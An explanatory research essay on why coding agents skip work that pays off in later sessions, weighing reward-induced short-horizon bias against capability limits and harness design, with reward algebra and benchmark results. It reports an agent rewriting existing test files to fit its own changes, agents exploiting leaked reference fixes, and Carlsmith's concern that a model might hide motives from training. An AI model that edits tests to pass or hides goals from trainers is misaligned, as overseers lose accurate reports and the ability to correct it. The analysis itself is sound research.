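# Separating reward-induced short-horizon bias from capability limits and harness design in AI agents

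## The question and the three rival explanations

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by repeatedly running commands, reading and editing files, and checking the results until it judges the task done. These agents now work through successive tasks on the same codebase, and what an agent leaves behind in one task affects the next, as Froger, Bettini and colleagues note in *No Reset* (2026). Some useful work therefore brings benefits only in later tasks. When an agent neglects that work, the cause may be the rewards used to train it, a lack of skill, or the software that runs it.

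Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a bug that makes a web application show the wrong date to customers in some time zones. The agent spends forty steps on the task and learns along the way that the test suite fails unless a local database is running, and that the date handling is in a file with a misleading name. It fixes the bug, the tests pass, and it stops. With three or four more steps, it could have recorded both facts in a notes file. The next agent to work on the code starts from an empty conversation and has to rediscover them.

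Writing that note would have been a later-payoff action, meaning one that takes effort now and helps only in a later session. Other examples are adding a test that guards against a future mistake and turning a throwaway command into a reusable script. Some actions fit this definition only partly. Froger and colleagues saw agents write scripts unprompted and reuse them in later tasks, but those scripts also helped with the task at hand, so only the extra effort of making them reusable counts.

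Whether the agent made a mistake depends on how much the note would have been worth, and the evidence on this is mixed. *STRATUM* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026) had one model investigate eight real bugs and save notes, then gave the same symptoms to a smaller model with an empty context. With the notes, the smaller model named the file at fault in 21 of 24 trials. With only text search over the repository, it did so in 6 of 24 and used about 4.5 times as many input tokens. This is close to a best case, since the notes described the same bug that the second model faced. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) had agents write general overview files for repositories and found no significant effect on success, while costs rose by 20% on one benchmark and 23% on the other. An agent may therefore be right not to write that sort of file. The example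 assumes that the note was worth writing, and an experiment has to establish this before it counts a missing note as a fault.

### How developers train and run such an agent

Training starts with pretraining, where the model learns to predict text from huge datasets. Everything after that is post-training. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes two post-training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates demonstrations. Reinforcement learning (RL) doesn't require demonstrations, because a reward function scores the model's own attempts. Developers save copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints, throughout training.

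For coding agents, the reward usually comes from tests. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure behind 122 training runs at Amazon. The trainer opens an isolated copy of a repository from before a known fix and gives the agent the issue. The agent runs commands and edits files until it stops. The trainer then extracts the agent's changes as a patch, applies the patch to a second copy, runs the tests there, and uses the result as the reward.

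To update the model, the trainer samples several attempts at the same task (Froger and colleagues use eight), scores each one, and subtracts a baseline, typically the group's average. Attempts that score above the baseline become more likely and those below it less likely, in proportion to the difference $R_i - b$, where $R_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$ and $b$ is the baseline. Suppose three of eight attempts at the date bug pass and earn 1, while five fail and earn 0. The average is 0.375, so the difference is +0.625 for each passing attempt and −0.375 for each failing one. If one of the passing attempts also left a careful note, it would get the same +0.625 as the other two. A note inside the repository would be carried along with the patch, but the tests don't check it, and neither copy is opened in any later task.

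In single-task RL, the agent starts each task with a fresh context and is rewarded only for that task's outcome. Froger and colleagues describe this as the typical way to train agents. Whether such training merely fails to reward notes or actively discourages them depends on how much the extra steps reduce reward, which is a theoretical question.

After training, the agent runs inside a harness (also called a scaffold), the software around the model that supplies its prompt, tools, memory and context limits. *MedicalHarness* (2026) defines the harness as what determines what the model sees, how its actions take effect and when the run ends. The context window is a hard limit on how much text the model can take in at once. When a conversation nears that limit, many harnesses apply compaction, in which the model summarises the history and continues from the summary. Claude Code, Anthropic's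 coding agent, continues with the summary and the five files it accessed most recently, according to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*. Files on disk can remain after compaction and after the conversation ends, and a harness may load some of them automatically at the start of the next conversation.

A session is one stretch of an agent's work on a task, after which the harness may clear the conversation while some files or notes survive. (In a persistent session, the harness doesn't clear the conversation, and the agent goes straight on to further tasks.) An episode is the stretch of behaviour over which training adds up reward. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of long-running agents, calls mixing the two a common source of confusion in work on memory, where "long-term" sometimes means beyond the episode and sometimes beyond the session. An episode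 can be longer than one context window. OpenAI trained GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max to work across several windows by compaction (*GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max System Card*, 2025). Reward on such a task can favour a summary that helps later in the same task, but it gives nothing for a note that helps with the next task unless the episode includes that task too.

### Three explanations for the missing note

The explanation that motivates most of the research is short-horizon bias, a tendency, produced by the training reward, to give actions whose benefits come later less weight than their total benefit warrants. On this account, the agent in the example could have written a good note but stopped because, over many thousands of training tasks, nothing it did after the tests passed had affected its reward.

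A capability limit would give the same result. The agent may be unable to judge what a later session will need, to record it well, or to find and use the record afterwards. Judging what will be needed is hard for anyone, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says it is "difficult to know which tokens the future turns will need". Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) gives an example of weak notes, in which two Claude models play Pokémon with a folder for notes. After 14,000 steps the older one, Sonnet 3.5, had got no further than the game's second town. It had filled its folder with 31 files, and two of them, on caterpillar Pokémon, were almost identical. Opus 4.6 at the same point had ten organised files, including lessons from its own failures, and three gym badges. Sonnet 3.5 was plainly willing to write but lacked a sense of what to write down. However, the two models differ in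 so much of their training that the contrast can't settle where the better sense came from.

Or the cause may be the harness. The prompt may ask only for a fix, or there may be nowhere to leave a note that anyone will read. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source coding harnesses and found five, including the widely used OpenHands and SWE-agent, that save nothing the agent learns for later sessions. An agent that skips the note in one of those harnesses is behaving sensibly. Cline and Gemini CLI give the model a tool for writing lasting instructions to itself. Codex CLI has a background process that extracts memories from past sessions. The working model doesn't choose what to keep, so the lack of a deliberate note there is weak evidence about the model's priorities. Claude Code, which Rombaut left out because its source was not public, keeps a memory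 directory for each project, according to *Harness Engineering* (2026).

The log of the date-bug session shows the tests passing and then the agent stopping. This could happen if the agent had learned in training to disregard later sessions, if it didn't realise the database detail was worth keeping, or if it had no reason to expect a later session. *DoGBench* (2026), which measures agents' user-facing documentation against expert standards, reports failures that are ambiguous in the same way. They may come from a poor model of the reader, from missing context about how people use the software, or from training rewards too coarse to teach anything better.

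One cause can also contribute to another. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (2026) studied agents that have to ask for information before they answer. When the agents were rewarded for the final outcome, their reward rose during training but their choice of questions didn't improve. The paper's explanation is that a model that is bad at updating its beliefs gains little from a good question, so training has little to reinforce. The same could happen with the notes an agent writes for later sessions. If those sessions make poor use of the notes, even a reward that counted those sessions would hardly teach the agent to write them, and a capability limit would look like a reward problem.

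Experiments can do better than logs because they change one thing and watch what follows. One kind compares checkpoints of the same model before and after single-task RL. Another uses an oracle condition, in which the experimenter replaces one part of the agent's memory process with a correct answer, for instance by handing the next session a good note. A further kind keeps the checkpoint and changes the prompt or the rest of the harness. The explanations make different predictions:

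| Explanation | Change the checkpoint, keep the harness | Replace part of the memory | Change the prompt or harness, keep the checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-horizon bias | Worthwhile notes become rarer after single-task RL, and less so if the reward also counts later tasks | Later sessions make good use of a note the experimenter supplies; the missing step is the agent's choice to write one | A direct request brings good notes; a notes folder without a request brings few |
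| Capability limit | Notes improve as general skill improves; single-task RL need not make them rarer | Success recovers when the experimenter replaces the weak step, be it choosing, writing or finding | A direct request brings notes, but they help little |
| Harness design | All checkpoints skip notes in the poor harness and write them in a better one | A good note helps if the harness loads it, and is lost if the harness does not | A place for notes, plus word that later sessions will come, brings useful notes |

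No single column is enough to identify the cause. If the agent writes an excellent note as soon as the prompt asks for one, that rules out a serious inability to write notes. But the request could equally well have overridden a trained habit or told the agent something it didn't know, that someone will read the note. To tell those two explanations apart, one would give the same prompts to checkpoints from before and after the RL run. That already varies both the prompt and the checkpoint, and a full factorial experiment takes this further. There may also be more than one cause. Half of the neglect might come from training and half from a prompt that never mentions what happens later.

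### What "base model" means in these comparisons

Comparing checkpoints requires knowing what the earlier model was. Many papers call it the "base model", but they mean different things by the term. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), base models are raw language models with no further training to follow instructions. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term for whatever model an RL run starts from. "Starting checkpoint" is the safer name for a model in this second sense, which has usually been through a good deal of post-training already.

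The "base model" in *No Reset*, Muse Glimmer 30B, had already been trained with RL. According to *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), Meta trained it to imitate a larger model, then on records of agents using tools, then with supervised fine-tuning, and then with more imitation and RL on task success, among other goals, with penalties for length. Meta also collected high-reward transcripts from the larger model's own RL runs as teaching material. If rewarding one task at a time does produce short-horizon bias, this checkpoint may have had a fair amount of it before the experiment began. Further single-task RL might then change little, and a careless reader would conclude that reward has no effect on notes.

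Starting from a purely pretrained model creates a different problem, because the model may be too weak at agent work for its missing notes to mean anything. The starting point also changes what RL achieves. In *PRISM* (2026), four pretrained models scored about 37 points lower in mathematics when RL was applied directly than when it followed an intermediate stage of training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that RL applied directly to a pretrained checkpoint widened the range of problems the model could solve, whereas RL after supervised fine-tuning mostly improved its performance on problems it could already solve. Recent base models may not be purely pretrained either, since according to the stylistic benchmark they may have learned from the output of other language models. The cleanest comparison available is between two runs that start from the same checkpoint, use the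 same tasks and differ only in the reward. This comparison still measures only what the new reward adds to what the checkpoint had already learned.

### Why the cause matters

Each cause needs a different fix. If the reward produced the neglect, developers would have to change training so that an action earns credit for its effects on later tasks. Froger and colleagues judged it prohibitively expensive to train on full sequences of 20 to 50 tasks, so they trained on six at a time. If the agent can't tell what is worth saving, extending the reward to later tasks may achieve little until the model gets better at choosing, writing or finding notes. If the harness is at fault, retraining would be a waste, because an afternoon's work on a prompt and a notes folder may be enough.

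Chen and colleagues count the question of how much long-task ability comes from the model and how much from the harness among the field's most consequential open measurement problems. Developers have to act before anyone has solved it, and they tend to change the harness because it is easy to change. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept wrapping up tasks too early as it neared its context limit, Anthropic's engineers added resets that cleared the context window. The behaviour was gone in the next model they tried, Opus 4.5, and the resets were no longer needed. A standing reminder to write notes could become unnecessary in the same way. It could also hide a trained bias, and the model would neglect its notes again in any harness that left the reminder out.

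## What rewarding one session at a time should teach, in theory

Single-task RL won't necessarily teach an agent to neglect whatever comes after the current task. The reward may cover more of what happens later than the developers think, and a habit can persist without being rewarded.

### How far ahead the reward reaches

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a long analysis of whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The intuitive episode is the natural unit that developers chose to reward at its end, such as a game of chess, a chat with a user or a bug fix. The incentivised episode is the span of time whose consequences training actually uses to adjust the model. It includes only consequences that influenced an update to the weights. If training ran from January to July, the incentivised episode can't be longer than six months,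 because nothing later could have affected an update. It can also be much shorter. For the agent fixing the date bug, it ends when the trainer runs the tests on the patch.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* uses a simpler test, under which actions belong to the same episode if they share a reward. One transcript therefore contains two episodes if a developer scores an agent's fix and its review of that fix separately. Several transcripts that receive a joint score form a single episode.

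Carlsmith uses a small game to show how the unit developers call an episode can differ from the unit that training incentivises. An agent makes one choice a day, and the developers call each day an episode. The agent can take 1 point for itself, or take nothing and give 10 points to the next day's agent. If yesterday's agent gave, today's agent gets 11 points for taking and 10 for giving; otherwise it gets 1 for taking and 0 for giving. Taking therefore always earns one more point that day, but an agent that always gives would average about 10 points a day, compared with 1 for an agent that always takes. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) ran tests of this kind on simple agents. Plain policy-gradient training, one of the family of methods that developers use on coding agents, taught them to take.

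A little algebra explains this result. A policy-gradient update multiplies the reward by the direction that makes the chosen action more likely. Let $c(s)$ be the points inherited from yesterday in situation $s$, and let $\pi(a \mid s)$ be the probability of action $a$. The inherited points are the same whatever the agent does today, so their average contribution to the update is

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, \nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)\, c(s) = c(s)\, \nabla \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = 0,$$

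since the probabilities always sum to 1. Yesterday's gift makes today's reward larger but favours neither choice. Carlsmith was openly unsure about this point, and wondered whether an agent that starts in a good position, and so does better than expected, might have its generosity reinforced after all. On average over today's choices, the effect cancels.

Other training methods behave differently. Q-learning keeps a running estimate of the reward that follows each action, and with some settings it learned to give almost 90% of the time. The agent tended to give on consecutive days, so its estimate for "give" included the reward from the previous day's gift. A method that trained a population of agents and kept the most successful also selected for giving. Developers do something similar when they train several versions of a model and release the one that does best on long projects, although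 Carlsmith expects this selection to be weak compared with the gradient updates.

In single-task RL, no state carries over from one task to the next, so the incentivised episode is the single task, as the developers intended. That could change if they trained agents on a persistent repository or on live use.

A reward that stops at the end of a session can still teach an agent to prepare for later ones, if whoever assigns the reward values preparation. *MONA* (2025) uses this idea for training. The trainer optimises each step only for its immediate reward, but that reward includes an overseer's estimate of how much the step improves future prospects. An overseer who thinks a note will be useful can reward the agent as soon as it writes the note, even if no later session takes place. A researcher checking whether a model's training neglected later sessions therefore needs to know what the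 graders were looking for as well as when the episode ended.

### The note in numbers

Suppose that writing a careful note lowers the chance of success in the current session by 2 percentage points, because the agent sometimes needs those steps for the fix. The note then raises the chance of success by 10 points in each of five later sessions. Each success counts as 1. Reward for this session alone values the note at −0.02. The sum over all six sessions values it at

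$$-0.02 + 5 \times 0.10 = +0.48.$$

Under the first reward the note is a small mistake. Under the second it's worth nearly half a solved task.

These values also determine how strongly training pushes the agent towards or away from writing the note. Suppose the agent writes the note with probability $p$, set by a single adjustable number, the log-odds of writing it. Expected reward changes with that number at the rate $p(1-p)\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the value of the note. At $p = 0.1$, this rate is −0.0018 for the single-session reward and +0.0432 for the six-session sum, so the second push is 24 times as strong and in the opposite direction. Both pushes shrink towards zero as the note becomes rare.

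A push of −0.0018 is easy to miss. If 60% of attempts succeed without the note and 58% with it, an experimenter would need about 4,800 attempts of each kind before the difference was twice its standard error. About 50 of each would be enough to detect the difference in the six-session sum if the sessions' outcomes were independent. A short RL run in which notes don't become rarer is therefore weak evidence that single-session reward is harmless. A developer's full training run may include enough attempts for the same small push to add up.

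There are intermediate cases. RL often discounts later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ for each step of delay, and the formula for the discounted sum in *Fitness-Seekers* is

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

If each session counts as one step, single-session reward is the case $\gamma = 0$, and the example note breaks even at a $\gamma$ of about one sixth. At $\gamma = 0.5$ the note is worth about +0.077, so an agent trained with that discount should still write it. But the agent should skip a note that lowers the score by 10 points now and brings the same later benefits, because that note's discounted value is just below zero, even though its undiscounted value is +0.40. Short-horizon bias is therefore a matter of degree, and an agent that writes some notes may still have it.

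### Pressure against the note, or no pressure at all

The −0.02 in the example arose because writing the note lowered the reward. Discussions of this subject often don't distinguish notes that lower the reward from notes that don't affect it, but training affects them differently.

If writing the note lowers the expected reward, training discourages it. The reward may include an explicit penalty, such as the length penalties Meta used on Muse Glimmer 30B, but the effect can also arise unintentionally. *DPEPO* (2026), which trains agents to explore several environments in parallel, has no explicit penalty for exploring too much, but an agent that exceeds its context limit fails the task. Any extra step that brings an agent closer to such a limit therefore lowers its expected reward.

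A small length penalty can discourage an agent from writing a note as strongly as failing the task would. Suppose eight attempts all pass, but one also wrote a note and lost 0.01 for length. Without the penalty, the eight rewards would be equal, and *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) explains that a group with equal rewards gives no learning signal. With the penalty, the reward for the attempt with the note is 0.00875 below the group's average. Some versions of the algorithm then divide this difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which gives −2.65. The attempt would have received the same −2.65 if it had been the only one of the eight to fail.

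Penalties can also stop an agent from trying things it needs to try. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) had small agents search for a hidden path and penalized them 1/128 of a point for each step off it. The penalty didn't change which policy was best, because the best policy never leaves the path, but it drove success to zero for every network design tested. The agents wandered among squares they had found to be safe until time ran out. The same penalty didn't cause this failure in a second environment, which had no penalty-free place to wait. Coding is very different from searching a maze, but a coding agent also has a safe option with no penalty, which is to stop once the tests pass.

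*SAAS* (2026) warns that when agents search for information, a uniform penalty on searches discourages necessary searches as well as wasteful ones, because the penalty is the same regardless of each search's purpose. Similarly, a length penalty applies equally to a useful note and to aimless rereading.

Now suppose the agent has finished the fix, has plenty of steps left, and earns the same reward whether it writes the note or stops. As in the algebra for yesterday's gift, a reward that is the same for every choice doesn't make any choice more or less likely on average. If earlier training gave the model a habit of leaving notes, the habit may survive even though this training never rewarded it.

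*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin et al., 2026) proves a version of this for a simple classifier. Several outputs express the same answer in different styles ("4", "four"), and the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct. If the model starts with no preference among styles, RL with exact gradients never gives it one, whereas supervised fine-tuning on a teacher that favours one style does. Leaving a note after finishing a fix resembles a choice of style if the note doesn't affect the reward.

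But the proof assumes that neutral starting point, and a real model won't have one. In the classifier's update rule, each output's score changes in proportion to its current probability. If nine out of ten correct answers come in one style, the score for that style rises nine times as fast as the other's whenever the answer is right, even though both styles earn the same reward. (It also falls faster when the answer is wrong, so the net drift depends on how often the model succeeds.) A habit that is already in the minority can become rarer this way even if it doesn't reduce the reward. How much this matters for notes depends on how the agent makes the choice. If it decides whether to write a note separately, after the fix, the average update to that choice is zero. If note-writing is part of a slower, more careful way of working that competes with a quick one from the first step, the comparison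 with the classifier is closer. Trainers also estimate the gradient from a handful of attempts, so individual updates aren't zero even when their average is, and a habit that doesn't affect reward can become more or less common by chance.

Experiments on forgetting suggest that older habits have a fair chance of surviving RL. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that language models forgot less of their earlier abilities under RL than under supervised fine-tuning. However, *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) trained two vision-language models on a series of tasks and found that their behaviour on earlier tasks shifted substantially more under an existing RL method, GSPO, than under the paper's own method, and that the gap widened in later stages. Both papers concern tasks that a model had already learned, and an unprompted habit such as leaving notes might be more or less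 fragile.

### Why a rarely tried action can become rarer

An action can also lose ground when the reward would favour it, simply because the model hardly ever tries it. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, built a puzzle world to measure how outcome reward changes an agent's willingness to give up a familiar action. A locked chest blocks the exit, with a key and a hammer beside it. Normally the key works 80% of the time and the hammer never does. In a few games the world has changed, so that the key never works and the hammer opens the chest. If 5% of chests have changed, an ideal player who has seen the key fail $k$ times should believe in a change with probability

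$$\pi(k) = \frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.2^k}.$$

The player's belief is 21% after one failure and 57% after two. With one try left, the hammer is the better choice once that belief exceeds about 44%, so the player should switch after the second failure.

The researchers trained small language models from scratch on nine million games by a scripted player who switched with exactly these probabilities. The models copied it closely, choosing the hammer 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two. The researchers then used RL to reward the models for leaving the room in time, and these rates moved to 10% and 77%. Where 30% of chests had changed, the rate after one failure rose from 67% to 84%. RL moved choices towards the better tool, whether that was the key or the hammer, although one might have expected it to entrench the key because most winning games use it.

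This worked only when the starting model already switched often enough. The researchers varied how often the training games showed a switch after two failures. When 1 in 23 such decisions was a switch, 9 of 10 RL runs with small groups of attempts learned to switch. At 1 in 232 or rarer, none of 90 runs did, and RL cut the model's already small probability of choosing the hammer by a quarter to a half. The hammer was still the better choice, but the model almost never tried it, and the key won often enough to keep earning reward.

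The best predictor of a run's success was the number of groups expected to contain at least one attempt that switched and won. Runs with about 35 such groups had even odds of success, those with 10 had roughly a one in ten chance, and those with 80 had a nine in ten chance. Counting individual attempts predicted success less well, because a second winner in the same group adds little. Whether the switch was too rare to learn also depended on the amount of training. With four to eight times as much, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch at a rate of 1 in 232.

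Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, found a similar pattern in larger pretrained models that had to produce a particular film quotation. A model that initially produced it about 3.5% of the time showed no visible progress for 40 steps, then learned to produce it. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned, though its size may have contributed. They argue that the limit applies to all-or-nothing rewards, and that accurate partial credit can teach behaviour the starting model almost never shows.

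Notes are a worse case than the hammer, which could win within the episode. A note that helps only later never makes its own session succeed. Under single-session reward, the expected number of groups in which such a note wins is therefore zero, however many notes the agent writes, and a bigger budget won't change that.

If the reward does count later tasks, it matters how often the agent writes useful notes before training. An agent that writes a useful note once in a thousand sessions may not learn to write more. An experimenter comparing the two rewards would then see no difference, and the result would look like a capability limit. The experiment should therefore report this rate for the starting checkpoint. It also needs several runs with each reward, since in the puzzle world 138 of 210 runs learned to switch for none of the nine types of obstacle, 53 for all nine, and only 19 for some.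 The figure of 35 groups comes from that world and its models of at most 85 million parameters, so it should not be applied to coding agents.

### Would the model care about later sessions?

So far, this section has treated note-writing as a habit. Some AI safety researchers focus instead on motives. If RL taught a model to pursue reward, the model might pursue it only in the current episode or in later ones too. In the second case, it would have a reason to write notes even if training never rewarded them.

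The case for the narrow motive begins with agents trained to work together. When several instances of a model share a codebase, developers are likely to score each one on its own subtask, because a joint score makes it hard to tell whose work helped. Effort spent helping the others then lowers an instance's own score, so training discourages helping. Leaving a note for the agent in a later session is another way of helping an instance, so training would discourage that too.

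The argument depends mostly on the premise about scoring. If the developers score the whole project, all the instances belong to one episode in Redwood Research's sense, and training rewards helping. The argument also requires the instances to affect one another during training. In ordinary single-task RL they don't, so a wish to help later sessions rarely reduces reward. Carlsmith's version has the same condition, since training penalises a longer-term goal only where it leads the model to give up reward on the episode. Carlsmith's example is a model that has five minutes to solve a maths problem and spends them writing a letter urging the world to solve it some time in the next century.

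One argument for the wider motive starts with pretraining text, which mostly refers to an AI system by name, as one thing, and seldom treats each conversation as a separate individual. Later training may add a stable character that all of the model's conversations share. A model that enters RL with this self-image might count a later session's success as its own, and if RL never penalizes that view, it can persist. Carlsmith also gives a simpler reason, which is that goals don't have time limits by default, so a model that has learned the goal of getting a problem solved need not lose that goal when the session ends.

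Carlsmith also doubts that a model will measure time as its trainers do. It may count steps or tokens rather than hours or days. Learning to finish within a budget of 100 actions is different from learning to disregard what happens tomorrow, but in the logs both would look like rushing to finish.

These arguments leave the outcome uncertain. A model's picture of itself may be easy to change, and a small change could be enough to move it from wanting reward in all its sessions to wanting it in this one. A model that understood its training might also hide a wider motive to keep training from changing it, which is Carlsmith's main concern. On balance, the narrow motive seems more likely where training episodes affect one another and developers score them separately. The wider motive is most likely where episodes are isolated, as they are in most single-task RL. Both arguments assume that the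 model pursues reward as a goal. An agent that stops when the tests pass may just be following a routine, with no preference about later sessions.

### Whether the habit carries over

Single-task RL does not directly teach an agent what to do when its work will be visible in a later session. Its behaviour in that case depends on how it generalises, and the same training could lead to more than one outcome.

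The agent may have learned to stop whenever the tests pass, even in a repository with well-kept notes and a list of next week's tasks. Or it may have learned to do so only in tasks that resemble its training tasks, with a fresh copy of the code and a single issue to fix. In that case, clear signs of later sessions might bring back whatever habit it had before training. A third possibility, which a change of prompt can test, is that the agent doesn't believe there will be later sessions. *Fitness-Seekers* acknowledges the same uncertainty about models that do pursue reward. It describes their behaviour after training as ambiguous, and considers it quite plausible that they would keep acting as if they were still being trained.

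The closest thing to direct evidence comes from the puzzle world. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the nine obstacles during RL, yet its probability of switching on that obstacle rose by 93 percentage points. What it had learned on the other obstacles carried over completely, but the obstacles differed only in the objects involved. An isolated bug fix and a project that runs for months differ in much more than that, so testing whether the habit carries over from one to the other requires observing agents as they work through successive tasks.

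## How released models behave across a series of tasks

Froger and colleagues observed three released models across a series of tasks by taking two existing benchmarks and removing the reset between tasks. They left the tasks and graders unchanged, so each task has one success rate in fresh sessions and another in a persistent session. The sequential gap is the persistent-session rate minus the fresh-session rate.

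GAIA2 tests personal assistants on a simulated smartphone with email, messages, a calendar and contacts. The researchers arranged 255 of its tasks into 20 sequences of 4 to 20, ordered so that doing one task correctly never interferes with a later one. The agent's conversation, its files and the state of the phone carry over from task to task, and so do its mistakes. SWE-Bench Pro consists of real GitHub issues. The researchers arranged 420 of them, from 11 repositories, into sequences of up to 40 that follow each project's history. Before each issue, the harness replaces the code with the version the issue starts from and tells the agent it has done so. The conversation and the agent's home directory are kept, but any test or notes file left in the repository is lost.

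Each model attempted every GAIA2 task five times and every SWE-Bench Pro issue three times, both with and without resets. The results, in percent, were:

| Model | Tasks | Average success, fresh → persistent | Solved in every run, fresh → persistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | GAIA2 Search | 87.6 → 86.2 | 70.0 → 68.8 |
| | GAIA2 Execution | 83.2 → 80.2 | 67.4 → 61.1 |
| | SWE-Bench Pro | 51.0 → 50.2 | 44.0 → 40.0 |
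| GPT-5.4 | GAIA2 Search | 90.2 → 92.1 | 76.2 → 81.2 |
| | GAIA2 Execution | 70.9 → 68.2 | 47.4 → 33.7 |
| | SWE-Bench Pro | 53.8 → 53.6 | 44.5 → 36.9 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | GAIA2 Search | 81.3 → 76.0 | 58.8 → 42.5 |
| | GAIA2 Execution | 70.1 → 63.8 | 38.9 → 30.5 |
| | SWE-Bench Pro | 50.4 → 44.3 | 41.2 → 30.5 |

On average, Opus 4.6 lost 1.7 points, GPT-5.4 lost 0.3, and DeepSeek v4 Pro lost 5.9. DeepSeek's drop on Execution is smaller than its margin of error, but its other two drops are clear. Consistency fell more than the average success rate did. The share of tasks that a model solved in every run fell in eight of the nine comparisons, while the share it solved at least once barely changed.

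All three models also produced 20% to 60% fewer output tokens per task. On GAIA2 the drop began with the second task, long before the context window could fill up. On SWE-Bench Pro the models looked at 24% to 32% fewer files and started editing sooner. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 lost almost no accuracy there, so they were probably skipping files they already knew rather than rushing to finish. DeepSeek cut its output by 60% and edited existing test files 542 times, compared with 56 times in fresh sessions, to make them fit its own broad changes to the code. This is more worrying because later work in a real project might depend on those tests.

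### Scripts that nobody asked for

The unprompted, reusable scripts mentioned earlier were Python files that agents kept in their home directories on GAIA2. For Opus 4.6, the share of tool calls that ran Python rose from 2.1% in fresh sessions to 8.9% in persistent ones. An agent that ignored later tasks would have little reason to keep such scripts.

But scripts also have an immediate benefit, keeping bulky records out of the context window, which may explain part of the increase. In a second experiment, which cut the window from 200,000 tokens to 32,000, Opus's Python share in fresh sessions rose to 9.5%, even though those sessions had no later task to prepare for. The smaller window alone had about as much effect on Opus as persistence did. For the other two models, persistence had the larger effect. GPT-5.4's share rose from 9.9% to 13.2% with the smaller window and to 15.3% with persistence,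 while DeepSeek's rose from 2.6% to 6.3% and 10.9%, respectively. These shares also include reruns of old scripts. The agents were clearly willing to make and reuse lasting tools, but it's much less clear that they made them with later tasks in mind.

Script quality also mattered. One agent wrote a script that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130, and the limit carried over to later tasks. An Opus 4.6 agent wrote a loop that continued until it had as many contacts as the app reported. Across 1,574 runs in persistent sessions, agents succeeded 77.2% of the time with scripts that had a fixed limit and 86.7% of the time with scripts that checked for completeness. The comparison pools all models and tasks without adjustment, so weaker models or harder tasks may account for some of the difference. Still, the completeness check is a good example of a small extra effort that may make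 no difference to the current task but prevent a failure in a later one.

### What the size of the context window explains

Information lost when the harness summarises the history can't be the main cause of the decline in persistent sessions on SWE-Bench Pro. If it were, a larger context window should help. Froger and colleagues gave the models a window of 1 million tokens, enough to keep nearly all of the history, and all three did worse. Their gaps widened to −4.3 points for GPT-5.4, −7.1 for Opus 4.6 and −15.1 for DeepSeek.

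A very small context window caused a different kind of harm. With a 32,000-token window on GAIA2, success in fresh sessions fell by 2 to 12 points, and two of the models wrote more in persistent sessions than in fresh ones because they had to regenerate what the summaries had dropped. Yet at this size, Opus 4.6 scored 5.6 points higher on Search in a persistent session than in fresh ones.

These results rule out one harness explanation, but they also show that a harness setting can have a large effect. Increasing the context window from 200,000 tokens to 1 million changed DeepSeek's gap on SWE-Bench Pro by 9 points, more than the difference between DeepSeek and GPT-5.4 at 200,000 tokens.

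In all of these runs the conversation carried over, so an agent could remember a fact without writing it down. In a pilot run that the researchers excluded, a misconfigured container had left the reference fixes in a hidden commit history. Agents that kept their conversation discovered this during the early issues and were solving everything by the third, whereas agents in fresh sessions never found the fixes. An agent that can recall earlier work this well has little need for a notes file, so its failure to write one is weak evidence of short-horizon bias.

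### Whether earlier tasks help with later ones

Qin, Deng and colleagues made a similar comparison with machine-learning research in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026). In each task, an agent has 30 minutes to build a predictive model or find a formula, and it can submit any number of solutions before choosing one. Related tasks follow one another in streams of three to five. In one stream, for example, all five tasks involve predicting different things from the same table of data. Five agents worked through the streams, once in a persistent session with all their files and once with a reset before every task.

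The main measure rewards finding good solutions early. If $r^*(t)$ is the best hidden-test score among the solutions submitted by time $t$, and $B$ is the time budget, the measure is

$$U = \frac{1}{B}\int_0^B r^*(t)\,dt.$$

If no better solution follows, a solution that scores 0.8 gives 0.64 when it is found after 6 of the 30 minutes and 0.32 when it is found after 18.

All five agents did better on this measure in persistent sessions. On a scale of 0 to 100, the gains ranged from 3.0 points for GPT-5.4 to 20.9 for Sonnet 4.6 and 21.3 for Kimi K3. The final solutions hardly improved, except for Sonnet 4.6's, which gained 7.6 points. The other four agents' final scores changed by between −0.9 and +0.4 points. Averaged over the agents, persistent sessions' lead in the best score so far shrank from 24.0 points a quarter of the way through the budget to 1.2 at the deadline.

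Persistent sessions helped mostly because agents reached a first valid solution sooner. Kimi K3 took 9.5 minutes to reach one in a persistent session and 18.7 after a reset. When the researchers measured time and score from the first valid solution onward, no agent still had an advantage. All but one agent had only a single pair of runs per stream, so the small differences in final scores may be noise.

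A further test separated the effect of written notes from that of the rest of the session. Every task started fresh, and the agent received either notes that an agent had written about earlier tasks in the same stream, notes from an unrelated stream, or no notes. Compared with no notes, relevant notes raised Sonnet 4.6's final score by 14.7 points and unrelated notes raised it by 14.9. For GPT-5.4, the gains were 5.0 and 4.8. The test covered only four tasks, and the runs without notes may have scored low by chance. Still, any experiment on the value of notes needs the unrelated notes as a control, because without them an experimenter here would have credited the gain to the notes' content.

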